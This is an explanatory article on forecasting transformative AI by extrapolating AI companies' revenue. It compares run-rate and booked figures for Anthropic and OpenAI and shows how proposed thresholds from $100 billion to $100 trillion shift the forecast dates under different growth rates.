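# How the choice of revenue threshold changes extrapolated dates for transformative AI

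## The three numbers behind a revenue extrapolation

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by taking over most paid work and pushing world growth far above its present rate of about 3 percent a year. Nobody knows when such systems will arrive, but forecasters estimate the date by extending trends in computing power or test scores, or by surveying experts. They can also use the revenue figures that AI companies publish or leak. That revenue has grown very fast since 2023, and a forecaster can continue the curve until it reaches a level that would be hard to explain unless AI had transformed the economy.

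A revenue extrapolation needs three numbers: a starting revenue, a growth rate and a threshold, which is the yearly revenue that the forecaster takes as the sign that transformative AI has arrived. If AI revenue is $100 billion a year and triples every year, it reaches $900 billion after two years, so a forecaster with a $900 billion threshold puts the date two years out. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, set the threshold at the size of the whole world economy and found that AI revenue growing at 3x a year would reach it in about six years. They call the calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. They use it to argue that either the growth slows within six years or AI will have reshaped the economy.

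Revenue appeals to forecasters because customers pay for what they find useful, while a high test score doesn't guarantee usefulness. But each of the three numbers depends on the forecaster's choices, including the first, which looks like a plain fact.

### Growth rates and logarithmic scales

In everyday terms growth is a yearly factor, such as 3x. Formulas are simpler with the continuous growth rate g, the natural logarithm of that factor: 3x a year is a growth rate of 1.10, 2x is 0.69, and a 20 percent rise is 0.18. If the rate stays constant, revenue after t years is

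R(t) = R₀ · e^(gt),

where R₀ is the starting revenue. Continuous rates have the convenience that they add up. A year at 1.10 followed by a year at 0.69 makes 1.79, which is the logarithm of 6, and tripling and then doubling does indeed multiply revenue by six. So a forecaster can state the date for any growth curve, steady or slowing: revenue reaches the threshold T when the growth accumulated since the start equals ln(T/R₀). To go from $100 billion to $1 trillion, revenue must accumulate ln(10), or 2.30.

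A logarithmic chart shows the same idea. Equal ratios take up equal distances on it, so the step from $1 billion to $10 billion is as long as the step from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Revenue that triples every year makes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and revenue whose growth rate falls makes a curve that flattens. You and Bye plot the revenue of the leading AI companies this way. The threshold is a horizontal line, and the forecast date is where the two lines cross.

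### Run rates and booked revenue

Most of the revenue figures in circulation are run rates, which scale revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. A company that sells $5 billion in a month has a run rate of $60 billion. Run rates are more current than annual accounts, and the difference is large for a fast-growing company. If revenue triples every year, the total for the past twelve months is only about 61 percent of the current run rate, and it reaches any given level about five and a half months later than the run rate does.

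Anthropic has the best-documented run rate because it has been preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its registration document, *Form S-1* (Anthropic, 2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, and an amendment of 10 November put the run rate at about $81 billion on 31 October. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that the company multiplies the last 28 days' usage fees by 13, which covers 364 days, then adds one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. With invented figures of $4 billion in usage fees and $0.5 billion in subscriptions, the run rate would be $52 billion plus $6 billion, or $58 billion. Willison (2026) quoted the same formula in May from a Reuters Breakingviews column, so Anthropic's spring and autumn figures are probably comparable.

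Anthropic booked $16.956 billion from July to September, which Ehsan scales to about $67.8 billion a year, less than the run rate of about $71 billion on 30 September. Timing explains most of the gap, because the quarterly figure is an average centred on mid-August and the run rate is centred on mid-September. Revenue grew by about 4 percent in September, according to a calculation by the analyst Henry Blodget in The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026).

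The run rate then rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October alone, about 14 percent. A forecaster who extended September's pace for a year would have projected annual growth of 1.6x, while one who extended October's would have projected nearly 5x. Growth swings this much because of how the company charges. In the first half of 2026, according to The Irish Times, 83 percent of its revenue came from consumption, which customers can cut back from one week to the next, and little came from subscriptions. Anthropic cautions in its filing that nobody outside the company has verified the run rate, that holidays can move it, and that it can include money from customers whom the company later finds in breach of its usage policies. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from such customers, who probably include rival laboratories training on Claude's answers, as Mint's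 *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) notes.

OpenAI's revenue is harder to pin down. On 29 September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. In October Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, covered a fall in AI shares after a report that the true figure was well below what investors had believed. Other reports support the lower figure. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) that OpenAI told investors in September its annualised revenue was about $50 billion. It was also $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Bloomberg relayed in Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s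 Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) likewise describes the figure as unchanged from two months earlier.

Even $50 billion is well above the annual rate implied by OpenAI's quarterly revenue. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion a year at that rate, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Errors of this size have a fairly small effect on extrapolated dates. If OpenAI's revenue tripled every year, starting from $70 billion instead of a true $50 billion would bring every forecast date forward by less than four months.

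### What belongs in the count

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to add together because the companies account differently for sales made through larger firms' cloud platforms. You and Bye explain that Anthropic books the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI books only the share that the cloud provider passes on, which inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a republished Reuters story based on a confidential copy of the prospectus, puts Anthropic's 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds at about $2.16 billion, or 47 percent of its revenue. Anthropic paid back about $351 million of this in fees, or 16 percent, and recorded them as an expense. Subtracting the fees from revenue would have lowered the year's total by about 8 percent, which is less than a month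 of growth at 3x a year. The reverse correction, adding the share that cloud partners keep to OpenAI's revenue, could well be larger, but it cannot be calculated from the published figures.

A forecaster can also count the revenue of the whole market. Exponential View, a research firm that You and Bye cite, put the generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026, and by late August its estimate was approaching $200 billion. Exponential View counts a dollar only once, even if it passes from a customer through a cloud platform to an AI lab.

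The choice of which revenue to count mattered more in the past than it does now. An older Epoch AI dataset counts only what outside customers pay companies for models they built themselves. It excludes internal use, such as Google's use of its own models in its search engine, and resale, such as Microsoft selling access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's AI business reportedly ran at $13 billion a year in January 2025, compared with $6.5 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together at the start of that year, so the excluded resale was then perhaps the largest stream of AI revenue anywhere.

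Chip makers such as Nvidia are further up the supply chain, and the laboratories use their processors to train and run models. Chip sales figures are audited and prompt, but they measure what AI companies and their backers spend, which can far exceed what customers pay. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about $21 billion. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic had $70.7 billion of commitments, mostly for computing, falling due in the twelve months after 30 September, which almost equals its run rate on that date. Some of this money comes from investors betting on future revenue, so a forecaster who starts from chip sales has already built part of the forecast into the starting point. Adding chip sales to the laboratories' revenue would also count many dollars twice.

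The table compares the main counts. Its last column shows when each would reach $1 trillion if it grew 3x a year from the date given, though their actual growth rates may differ.

| What the figure counts | Yearly revenue | As of | Source | Reaches $1 trillion at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion | end of November 2026 | Business Standard | August 2029 |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | 31 October 2026 | Ehsan | February 2029 |
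| OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion | August 2026 | You and Bye | September 2028 |
| All generative AI | $175 billion | June 2026 | Exponential View, in You and Bye | January 2028 |

The extrapolated date varies by about a year and a half depending only on whose revenue is counted. The dates are also not quite comparable, because $1 trillion for one company is a much stronger sign of transformation than $1 trillion for an industry. A threshold therefore means little unless it specifies whose revenue has to reach it.

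Whether AI revenue has reached $100 billion a year, a milestone some forecasters have used, depends on whose revenue is counted and how it is measured. The generative AI market as a whole had passed that level by June 2026, and the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed it by August, though neither company has reached it alone. But the two together had not booked $100 billion in any twelve months up to September. OpenAI's third quarter was its best ever, so its last four quarters total at most four times that quarter's revenue, or $40 billion. Anthropic booked $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and less than $4.6 billion in all of 2025, which brings the combined total to under $78 billion.

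### World output and the common example

Some thresholds are shares of world output, so the forecaster also needs a figure for world GDP. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) estimates it at $118.2 trillion for 2025, at market exchange rates, and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026 and $158.4 trillion for 2031. The projections imply growth of about 4.6 percent a year in dollar terms from 2026 to 2031. The World Bank's figure for 2025, as Mint quotes it, is also $118 trillion. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, the IMF's figure for 2026 is $222.8 trillion, so 1 percent of world GDP is $2.2 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion. Market rates are the better match for companies that report their sales in dollars.

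Even so, dividing AI revenue by GDP gives only a rough measure of AI's size, not its share of the economy. GDP counts value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, and AI companies spend much of their revenue on chips, electricity and cloud services. A company whose revenue equals 1 percent of world GDP therefore contributes less than 1 percent of it. On the other hand, some of the value of AI never appears as revenue, such as the time users save beyond what they pay for.

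The example used in the calculations below starts with revenue of $100 billion a year on 1 September 2026, growing 3x a year at that moment. The revenue is rounded down from the $105 billion that You and Bye give for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the growth factor comes from their six-year calculation. The starting revenue is a little under a thousandth of world GDP. Later figures of $81 billion for Anthropic at the end of October and $50 billion for OpenAI add up to $131 billion, compared with about $120 billion on the example's curve at that date. Restarting from the newer total would bring every date in the example forward by only about a month, so the example keeps the round number.

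With the starting revenue and growth rate fixed, the extrapolated date depends only on the threshold, which varies far more than the starting figures do. Proposed thresholds range from $100 billion, which the two companies have already passed, to several percent of world GDP, which is roughly fifty times higher or more.

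## The thresholds people have proposed, from $100 billion to trillions

Proposed thresholds run from $100 billion to about $100 trillion a year. This thousandfold range is wider than the disagreement about any single event because forecasters have different events in mind, from the automation of programming inside one AI company to the automation of every office job in the world. They also differ over whose revenue to count.

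### The profit test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

The best-known $100 billion threshold is for profit. Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI once depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. In December 2024 The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported that under a 2023 agreement AGI required systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the systems had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

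That $100 billion is total profit over many years, not one year's revenue. A company with $40 billion of annual revenue and a 25 percent profit margin would take ten years to earn it. A company that loses money could pass $1 trillion of revenue without getting any closer to that total. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue.

The test no longer applies because Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract in October 2025. Lockwood writes in notes on the new terms that a panel now has to verify AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that reach AGI.

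### One company's revenue when AGI arrives

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the leading AI company will earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives. He defines AGI roughly as the point at which taking away the AIs would slow AI research more than taking away the people. He prefers revenue to test scores or computing power as a guide because it tracks effects on the world more directly.

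Larsen's upper threshold is a company with $10 trillion in revenue, equal to about 8 percent of world GDP. He supposes that the whole AI industry would then earn 50 to 100 percent of today's world GDP, which he thinks would probably require AGI. This assumes that the industry earns five to ten times as much as its leader. In the summer of 2026 the ratio was nearer three, with Anthropic at $65 billion and the generative AI market approaching $200 billion. At that ratio the industry would earn $30 trillion, about a quarter of world GDP, and AI that falls short of AGI could more plausibly earn that much.

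The lower end, $100 billion, comes instead from a judgement about when AGI will arrive. When Larsen wrote, Anthropic's revenue was roughly $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 billion within a year, and he thought AGI that soon was unlikely. Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, so someone who still thinks AGI is more than a year away would have to raise the lower end.

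Critics have also argued that $100 billion is too low. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion, and neither has anything close to AGI. One critic would set the threshold at $1 trillion or more and thinks $10 trillion is closer to right. The comparison with Walmart is not quite fair, because a retailer passes most of its revenue on to suppliers and mainly competes for money that shoppers would spend anyway. But it shows that $100 billion is ordinary revenue for a large company.

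Even $10 trillion might not require AGI. An AI that was outstanding at engineering, medicine and law but poor at manual work could perhaps earn that much after spreading through the economy for a decade. Defenders of Larsen's argument accept this but say that slightly better versions of today's models could not transform every industry in two or three years, so $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence of AGI if a company reached it quickly.

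### From revenue to GDP

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the economy and works back to revenue. His milestone is AI adding 20 percent to US GDP, or about $6 trillion a year. He assumes that AI's effect on GDP is ten times the revenue of AI companies, because their customers keep most of the value, and so arrives at $600 billion. In general,

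threshold = GDP effect ÷ multiplier,

where the multiplier is the number of dollars AI adds to GDP for each dollar its makers earn.

Suppose a firm pays $10 for AI to do work it used to pay a person $100 to do. If that person finds equally productive work elsewhere, the economy produces about $100 more than before, minus the cost of the chips and electricity the AI uses, so the multiplier is close to ten. If the person finds no other work, output stays the same and the $90 saving passes from the worker to the firm and its customers, so the multiplier is about zero. A multiplier of ten therefore requires both a low price for AI and productive work for the people it displaces.

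Greenblatt calls the number debatable. AI companies might keep more than a tenth of the value, and GDP might miss some of the rest, so he also considers multipliers of 5 and 3, which raise the threshold to $1.2 trillion and $2 trillion. Competition would lower the threshold. If rival companies cut the price of AI to a tenth and it does the same work, revenue falls to a tenth but the effect on GDP does not. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast made the similar point that with enough labs close to the frontier, capability could rise very far while competition holds revenue down.

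Economists can already look for the effects this assumption implies. OpenAI and Anthropic together had a revenue run rate of about $131 billion in the autumn of 2026. If half of that came from American customers, as Greenblatt assumes, a multiplier of ten would mean AI already adds about $650 billion a year to US GDP, or roughly 2 percent. An effect that large should show up in the national accounts, although some of it could lag behind the spending.

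The $600 billion covers only revenue from American customers, because Greenblatt compares it with the American half of AI companies' sales, so the companies' worldwide revenue would be about $1.2 trillion. It also indicates a transformed economy only if revenue reaches it quickly. If revenue grew 3x a year, AI's contribution would rise from about 7 to 20 percent of GDP in the final year, which alone would make GDP grow by about 12 percent (Greenblatt puts it at around 10). At 1.5x a year, the contribution would rise from 13 to 20 percent, and growth would be about 6 percent.

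### The wage bill of remote work

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, asks what AI would earn if it did all the work that people can do remotely. He starts with the US, where labour receives about 60 percent of GDP. Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated that jobs that can be done from home account for 46 percent of US wages. Multiplying the two gives 27.6 percent of GDP, which Erdil puts at $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so he multiplies by four to get about $30 trillion. He then cuts this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

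The cut is a judgement, and it implies that remote-capable wages are 16 percent of output outside the US, against 28 percent in the US. Erdil's figures imply a GDP of about $27 trillion for the US and $80 trillion for the rest of the world, so a world total of $20 trillion leaves $12.6 trillion of these wages outside the US. Using a US GDP of $30 trillion, as Greenblatt does, would raise the final figure only to about $22 trillion.

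The harder step is converting wages to revenue. The $20 trillion is what employers now pay people, so it works as a revenue threshold only if AI companies collect all of it. Greenblatt accepted $20 trillion as the value of automating remote work but assumed that AI companies would keep a tenth of it, which gave him $2 trillion. Both men are describing the same event, and their thresholds differ tenfold only because they assume AI companies keep different shares of the value.

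The share could be small, judging by part of Erdil's own argument. He estimates that at his projected long-run chip prices, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined, so about $1 trillion a year would match them. Erdil treats that amount as a minimum because he expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces. But if competition pushed prices down towards costs, revenue could be closer to Greenblatt's figure than to his. Cheaper AI would also lead customers to buy more of it, and nobody knows how much more.

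Erdil compares the $20 trillion with Nvidia's revenue, partly because Nvidia sells to large technology companies as well as AI laboratories. Using Nvidia's revenue makes his threshold more demanding than it looks, because Nvidia receives only part of what its customers spend. If Nvidia earned $20 trillion a year, its customers would have to earn more than that to stay in business.

The full $30 trillion figure also appears in Anthropic's pitch to shareholders, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026). Fortune compares such claims with the imagined future markets that internet companies advertised when they sold shares in the 1990s. A potential market is an estimate of what customers might one day spend, so it is not evidence that AI has automated anything.

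The same wage method works for single occupations. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, put yearly American pay at $118 billion for customer support, $229 billion for software engineering and $173 billion for research and development. AI companies that automated all three and collected the full wages would earn up to $520 billion a year. If they kept a tenth, they would earn $52 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together have already passed that amount, although none of these jobs is fully automated. Their revenue comes from many countries and many partly automated tasks, so the comparison does not refute the one-tenth assumption, but it does show that revenue is a poor guide to which jobs AI has taken over.

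### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project uses revenue to forecast a narrower milestone, which it calls the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group counts the revenue of the leading AI model developer, excluding Nvidia. It finds that this revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Each forecaster then guesses the leading company's revenue when it first has an automated coder.

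The group's other estimates imply a rough revenue level. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, thinks AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20x. He thinks the speed-up minus one, which has to rise from 1 to 19, doubles every five months, so it would take about 21 months to get there. The group's median estimates for the leading company's revenue growth are 5x to 7x a year, so revenue would grow about 17 to 31 times in that period. Starting from Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July, that would be $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion. In the group's full model the speed-up doubles faster as automation spreads, which could lower the level to several hundred billion dollars. These are inferences, and the forecasters' own guesses may differ.

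In Erdil's calculation, the $20 trillion is what customers would pay for the automated work itself. An AI company can replace its own programmers without anyone paying it to, so the automated coder threshold relies instead on a past correlation between models' capability and their revenue. Another reader of the forecast objected that corporate trials and favourable financing could keep revenue rising even if capability stopped improving. The group gives more weight to the programmers' speed-up than to revenue, because it finds it clearer which speed-up corresponds to an automated coder.

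### Ten trillion dollars and above

You and Bye write that a new industry earning more than $10 trillion a year would have a dramatic effect on the world. They set aside the exact relation between revenue and GDP, so the figure indicates scale and is not derived. They also mention a lower marker, AI revenue equal to a year's growth of the world economy. At 3 percent growth, that is about $3.8 trillion.

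A trillion dollars seems a much weaker sign to You and Bye. If test scores and revenue both rise quickly for another year and the two laboratories' combined revenue passes $300 billion, they expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if the models then stop improving, because customers take years to adopt what already exists.

The highest thresholds are close to the size of the whole economy. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates AI revenue to $100 trillion, a majority of world GDP. The project admits this is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but gives the method some weight because AI could in principle do everything. It also says it is unclear what revenue would count as AGI. Few would doubt that an industry of that size had transformed the economy, but the transformation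 would have begun long before AI revenue reached that level.

### Comparing the thresholds

Published counts of AI revenue can differ by far more than the laboratories' own figures do. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compared published figures for sales of AI to businesses and found that the highest was about forty times the lowest. The lowest, $37 billion, came from a survey of American buyers of generative AI, and the highest, $1.478 trillion, was the research firm Gartner's forecast for the whole AI market. Dubach's own total, which avoids double counting, is between $63 billion and $73 billion. S&P Global (2026) expects 58 companies to have $1.354 trillion of "AI-exposed" revenue by the end of 2026. AI revenue is already past $1 trillion on the broad counts but would have to grow about fifteenfold to reach it on Dubach's.

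Much of the spread between the thresholds comes from different assumptions about the share of the value that AI companies keep. Erdil's $20 trillion is 33 times Greenblatt's $600 billion. A factor of 3.3 comes from the milestones, since Erdil uses $20 trillion of wages worldwide and Greenblatt uses $6 trillion of American GDP. The remaining factor of ten arises because Greenblatt assumes AI companies keep a tenth of the value and Erdil assumes they keep all of it. Neither share is based on a measurement. Larsen's $10 trillion is for one company, and at the 2026 ratio of industry revenue to one company's revenue, it implies an industry of $30 trillion.

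The table compares the thresholds with the IMF's projection of $126.3 trillion for world GDP in 2026.

| Who | Milestone | What the figure counts | Amount per year | Share of world GDP | Multiple of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023 contract | AGI | Total profits owed to early investors | $100 billion, over all years | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Larsen, lower end | AGI | Leading AI company | $100 billion | 0.08% | 1 |
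| Greenblatt | AI adds 20% to US GDP | AI companies' US revenue | $600 billion | 0.5% | 6 |
| Greenblatt, converted to worldwide revenue | AI adds 20% to US GDP | AI companies' worldwide revenue | $1.2 trillion | 1% | 12 |
| AI Futures Project, inferred from its simple model | Automated coder | Leading AI company | $1.1 to $2 trillion | 0.9% to 1.6% | 11 to 20 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of remote work | AI companies | $2 trillion | 1.6% | 20 |
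| Larsen, upper end | AGI | Leading AI company | $10 trillion | 8% | 100 |
| You and Bye | Dramatic effect on the world | A new industry | Over $10 trillion | Over 8% | Over 100 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Wage bill, compared with Nvidia's revenue | $20 trillion | 16% | 200 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | AI is most of the world economy | AI companies | $100 trillion | 79% | 1,000 |

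## If growth stays constant, every tenfold rise costs the same few years

If revenue multiplies by the same factor every year, raising the threshold tenfold delays the forecast date by a fixed number of years. Going from $100 billion to $1 trillion adds the same delay as going from $10 trillion to $100 trillion. The delay depends only on the growth rate, and is about two years if revenue triples every year and nearly nine if it grows by 30 percent a year.

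### The waiting time and the tenfold delay

Revenue needs accumulated growth of ln(T/R₀) to reach the threshold T. At a constant rate g the waiting time in years is therefore

t = ln(T/R₀) ÷ g.

Now raise the threshold to 10T. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so ln(10T/R₀) equals ln(T/R₀) + ln(10), and the wait grows by

tenfold delay = ln(10) ÷ g = 2.30 ÷ g.

The delay is the same at every level because this second formula includes neither the threshold nor the starting revenue. All the figures in the table are calculated by applying the formula to five growth rates.

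| Revenue each year | Growth rate g | Delay if the threshold doubles | Delay if it rises tenfold | Time from $100 billion to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.30 | 0.3 years | 1.0 year | 3.0 years |
| 5x | 1.61 | 0.4 years | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 3x | 1.10 | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 2x | 0.69 | 1.0 year | 3.3 years | 10.0 years |
| 1.3x | 0.26 | 2.6 years | 8.8 years | 26.3 years |

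The fast rows are plausible. You and Bye calculate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at yearly rates of 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and 7.5x in the first eight months of 2026. At those rates, revenue takes 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1 years to rise tenfold. The bottom row is closer to the recent growth of mature technology giants, which You and Bye put at 20 to 30 percent a year.

In the common example, revenue reaches $1 trillion after 2.1 years, in early October 2028. It reaches $5 trillion after 3.6 years, in March 2030, and $10 trillion after 4.2 years, in November 2030. Doubling from $5 trillion to $10 trillion takes less than eight months.

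Each tenfold rise takes 2.1 years, but the first adds $900 billion of yearly revenue and the second adds $9 trillion. In the example, yearly revenue rises from $2.7 trillion in September 2029 to $8.1 trillion in September 2030. That $5.4 trillion increase is about four fifths of what the IMF's projections imply the world economy will add in a year at that time.

### Larsen's dates at 10x a year

Larsen dates AGI between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, when Anthropic's revenue would reach his lower and upper thresholds if it grew 10x a year. The arithmetic is right, because a hundredfold increase takes two years at that rate. His starting figure of $10 billion was slightly high. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic announcement that put the company's run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and starting from that figure delays both dates by about 17 days.

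The growth rate has held up so far. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), Anthropic's booked revenue rose by 1,089 percent in 2025, a factor of roughly 12. In the first nine months of 2026 it was about 1,200 percent higher than a year earlier, a factor of roughly 13. Larsen's line passes through $68 billion on 31 October 2026, and Anthropic's actual run rate that day was about $81 billion.

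The upper end of the line is much harder to believe. If Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 trillion to $10 trillion during 2028, it would bring in about $3.9 trillion in revenue that year. Its 2028 revenue target is about a twentieth of that, $190 billion to $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Larsen himself thinks the trend will probably slow, though he can imagine it continuing until AGI.

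The dates are sensitive to that assumption. If Anthropic's revenue grew 3x a year from the same $10 billion, it would reach $100 billion in February 2028 and $10 trillion in April 2032. The two ends of Larsen's range would then be more than four years apart instead of two.

One critic called the whole argument circular. If a company can earn $10 trillion only by building AGI, then projecting $10 trillion in revenue already assumes AGI and adds no evidence that it is coming. The critic compared this to extending Uber's early growth until half the world was driving for it. A defender replied that revenue growth measures how quickly AI is becoming useful, and that AI, unlike a taxi service, could in principle do all the work people do. The reply is fair, but it means that all of the evidence is in the growth rate. The threshold only converts that rate into a date, so anyone who doubts that tenfold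 growth will last has no reason to accept the date.

### Greenblatt's dates at 3x a year

In 2025, Greenblatt expected AI companies to take in about $20 billion that year, half of it from American customers. He assumed growth of 3x a year and a threshold of $600 billion in American revenue, and arrived at early or middle 2029. The formula gives a date in the same range. American revenue would have to rise 60 times, from $10 billion to $600 billion, which takes 3.7 years at 3x a year. Counting from the middle of 2025, it would reach the threshold in late March 2029.

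If each dollar of revenue adds $5 to GDP instead of $10, Greenblatt's threshold doubles and the date moves 0.6 years later, to November 2029. If it adds only $3, the date moves 1.1 years later, to April 2030. He estimated that the lower multipliers add about another year, which matches the larger delay. So if economists disagreed more than threefold about how much AI adds to output, the extrapolated date would move by about a year.

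He also extrapolated to the full automation of remote work, which he put at $2 trillion of worldwide revenue. Growing from $20 billion to $2 trillion takes 4.2 years, or until September 2029, and his own estimate was late 2029. The two milestones are quite different, but their dates are less than six months apart.

AI companies have since grown faster than Greenblatt assumed. His trend line puts worldwide revenue at about $72 billion on 1 September 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion in August. Starting instead from the common example's $100 billion, almost 40 percent more than his figure, brings the date for reaching $1.2 trillion worldwide forward by only three and a half months, from late March 2029 to early December 2028.

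Greenblatt thinks growth will probably slow and does not treat the extrapolation as his forecast. He gives roughly a 35 percent chance that revenue keeps growing at least exponentially until it passes $600 billion before 2030.

### Six years to the size of the world economy

You and Bye estimate six years, using an extrapolation they admit is naive. Current AI revenue is about a thousandth of the world economy, so it has to rise tenfold three times to match it. They treat growth of 3x a year as about tenfold every two years, so the three rises take six years.

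Without the rounding, AI revenue takes 6.5 years to grow from $105 billion to $126.3 trillion, the IMF's figure for world GDP in 2026, and gets there in early 2033. The exact size of the world economy hardly affects this. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* uses roughly $110 trillion, which shortens the wait by six weeks. Measuring GDP at purchasing power parity raises the target to $222.8 trillion and adds about six months. The world economy will also grow, and if it grows by 4.6 percent a year in dollar terms, AI revenue catches up after 6.7 years.

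You and Bye also give two nearer milestones on the same trend. They write that the leading laboratories are one to two years from matching the largest technology companies, and less than four years from matching a year's growth of the world economy. The formula gives revenue of $315 billion after one year and $945 billion after two. It also supports the second claim, since revenue takes 3.3 years to go from $105 billion to $3.8 trillion, which is 3 percent of world GDP.

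The AI Futures Project's extrapolation reaches $100 trillion in the early 2030s, and the common example reaches it in December 2032. Erdil's constant-growth version starts from Nvidia's revenue and takes seven to eight years to reach $20 trillion, but Erdil calls its assumption of no slowdown unrealistic.

### How much each kind of mistake costs

The threshold and the starting revenue enter the formula only as a ratio inside a logarithm, so an error of a given factor in either one shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, however long the wait. Overstating the starting revenue by a factor of two has the same effect as understating the threshold by a factor of two. The growth rate divides the whole expression, so an error in it scales the entire wait.

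If a forecaster starts from $100 billion in revenue and assumes revenue will grow 5x a year, the forecast date is 1.4 years away for a $1 trillion threshold and 2.9 years away for a $10 trillion threshold. The table shows how much later the true date would be after each mistake, also calculated by arithmetic.

| Mistake | Delay with a $1 trillion threshold | Delay with a $10 trillion threshold |
|---|---|---|
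| Starting revenue is really $50 billion | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |
| Threshold should be ten times higher | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Revenue really grows 2x a year | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |

If revenue grows 2x a year instead of the assumed 5x, reaching any threshold takes 2.3 times as long as predicted. This error shifts the date more than a tenfold error in the threshold does at 5x growth, provided the threshold is more than about six times the starting revenue, as most proposed thresholds are. The difference is smaller when growth is slow, because at 2x a year a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by 3.3 years.

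The mistakes also compound. A forecaster who expects 5x growth and a $1 trillion threshold puts the date 1.4 years away. If growth is actually 2x and the threshold is $10 trillion, the date is 6.6 years away, so the forecast is 5.2 years too early. Adding the two separate errors in the table's first column would give only 3.3 years. The combined error is larger because, at the slower growth rate, each tenfold rise takes 3.3 years instead of 1.4.

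OpenAI's disputed revenue is a real example of a wrong starting figure. Starting from the $70 billion that Mills reported, rather than $50 billion, moves any date by two and a half months if revenue grows 5x a year, but by 15 months if it grows 1.3x a year.

The later news about OpenAI matters far more if it is read as evidence about growth. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), the company's annualised revenue at the end of November was nearly 20 percent below its own outlook for the quarter. Lowering the starting revenue by 20 percent and keeping growth at 3x a year delays every date by about ten weeks, whereas lowering the growth of AI revenue to 2x a year from now on delays the common example's $10 trillion date by two and a half years.

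### Why the exact threshold can seem not to matter

These calculations explain why people who expect transformative AI soon often care little about the exact threshold. If revenue grows 10x a year, Larsen's threshold can be uncertain by a factor of a hundred and his dates will still span only two years. The critic who would raise his lower end from $100 billion to $1 trillion makes a substantial point about what AGI requires, but accepting it moves the early date only from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027.

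If revenue grows 3x a year, the same tenfold increase in the threshold delays the date by 2.1 years, which is still modest next to the range of opinion about when transformative AI will arrive. In the common example, revenue reaches Greenblatt's $2 trillion threshold for the automation of remote work in May 2029 and Erdil's $20 trillion threshold in June 2031. A forecaster who thinks 2030 is roughly right could decide that settling their disagreement is not worth the effort.

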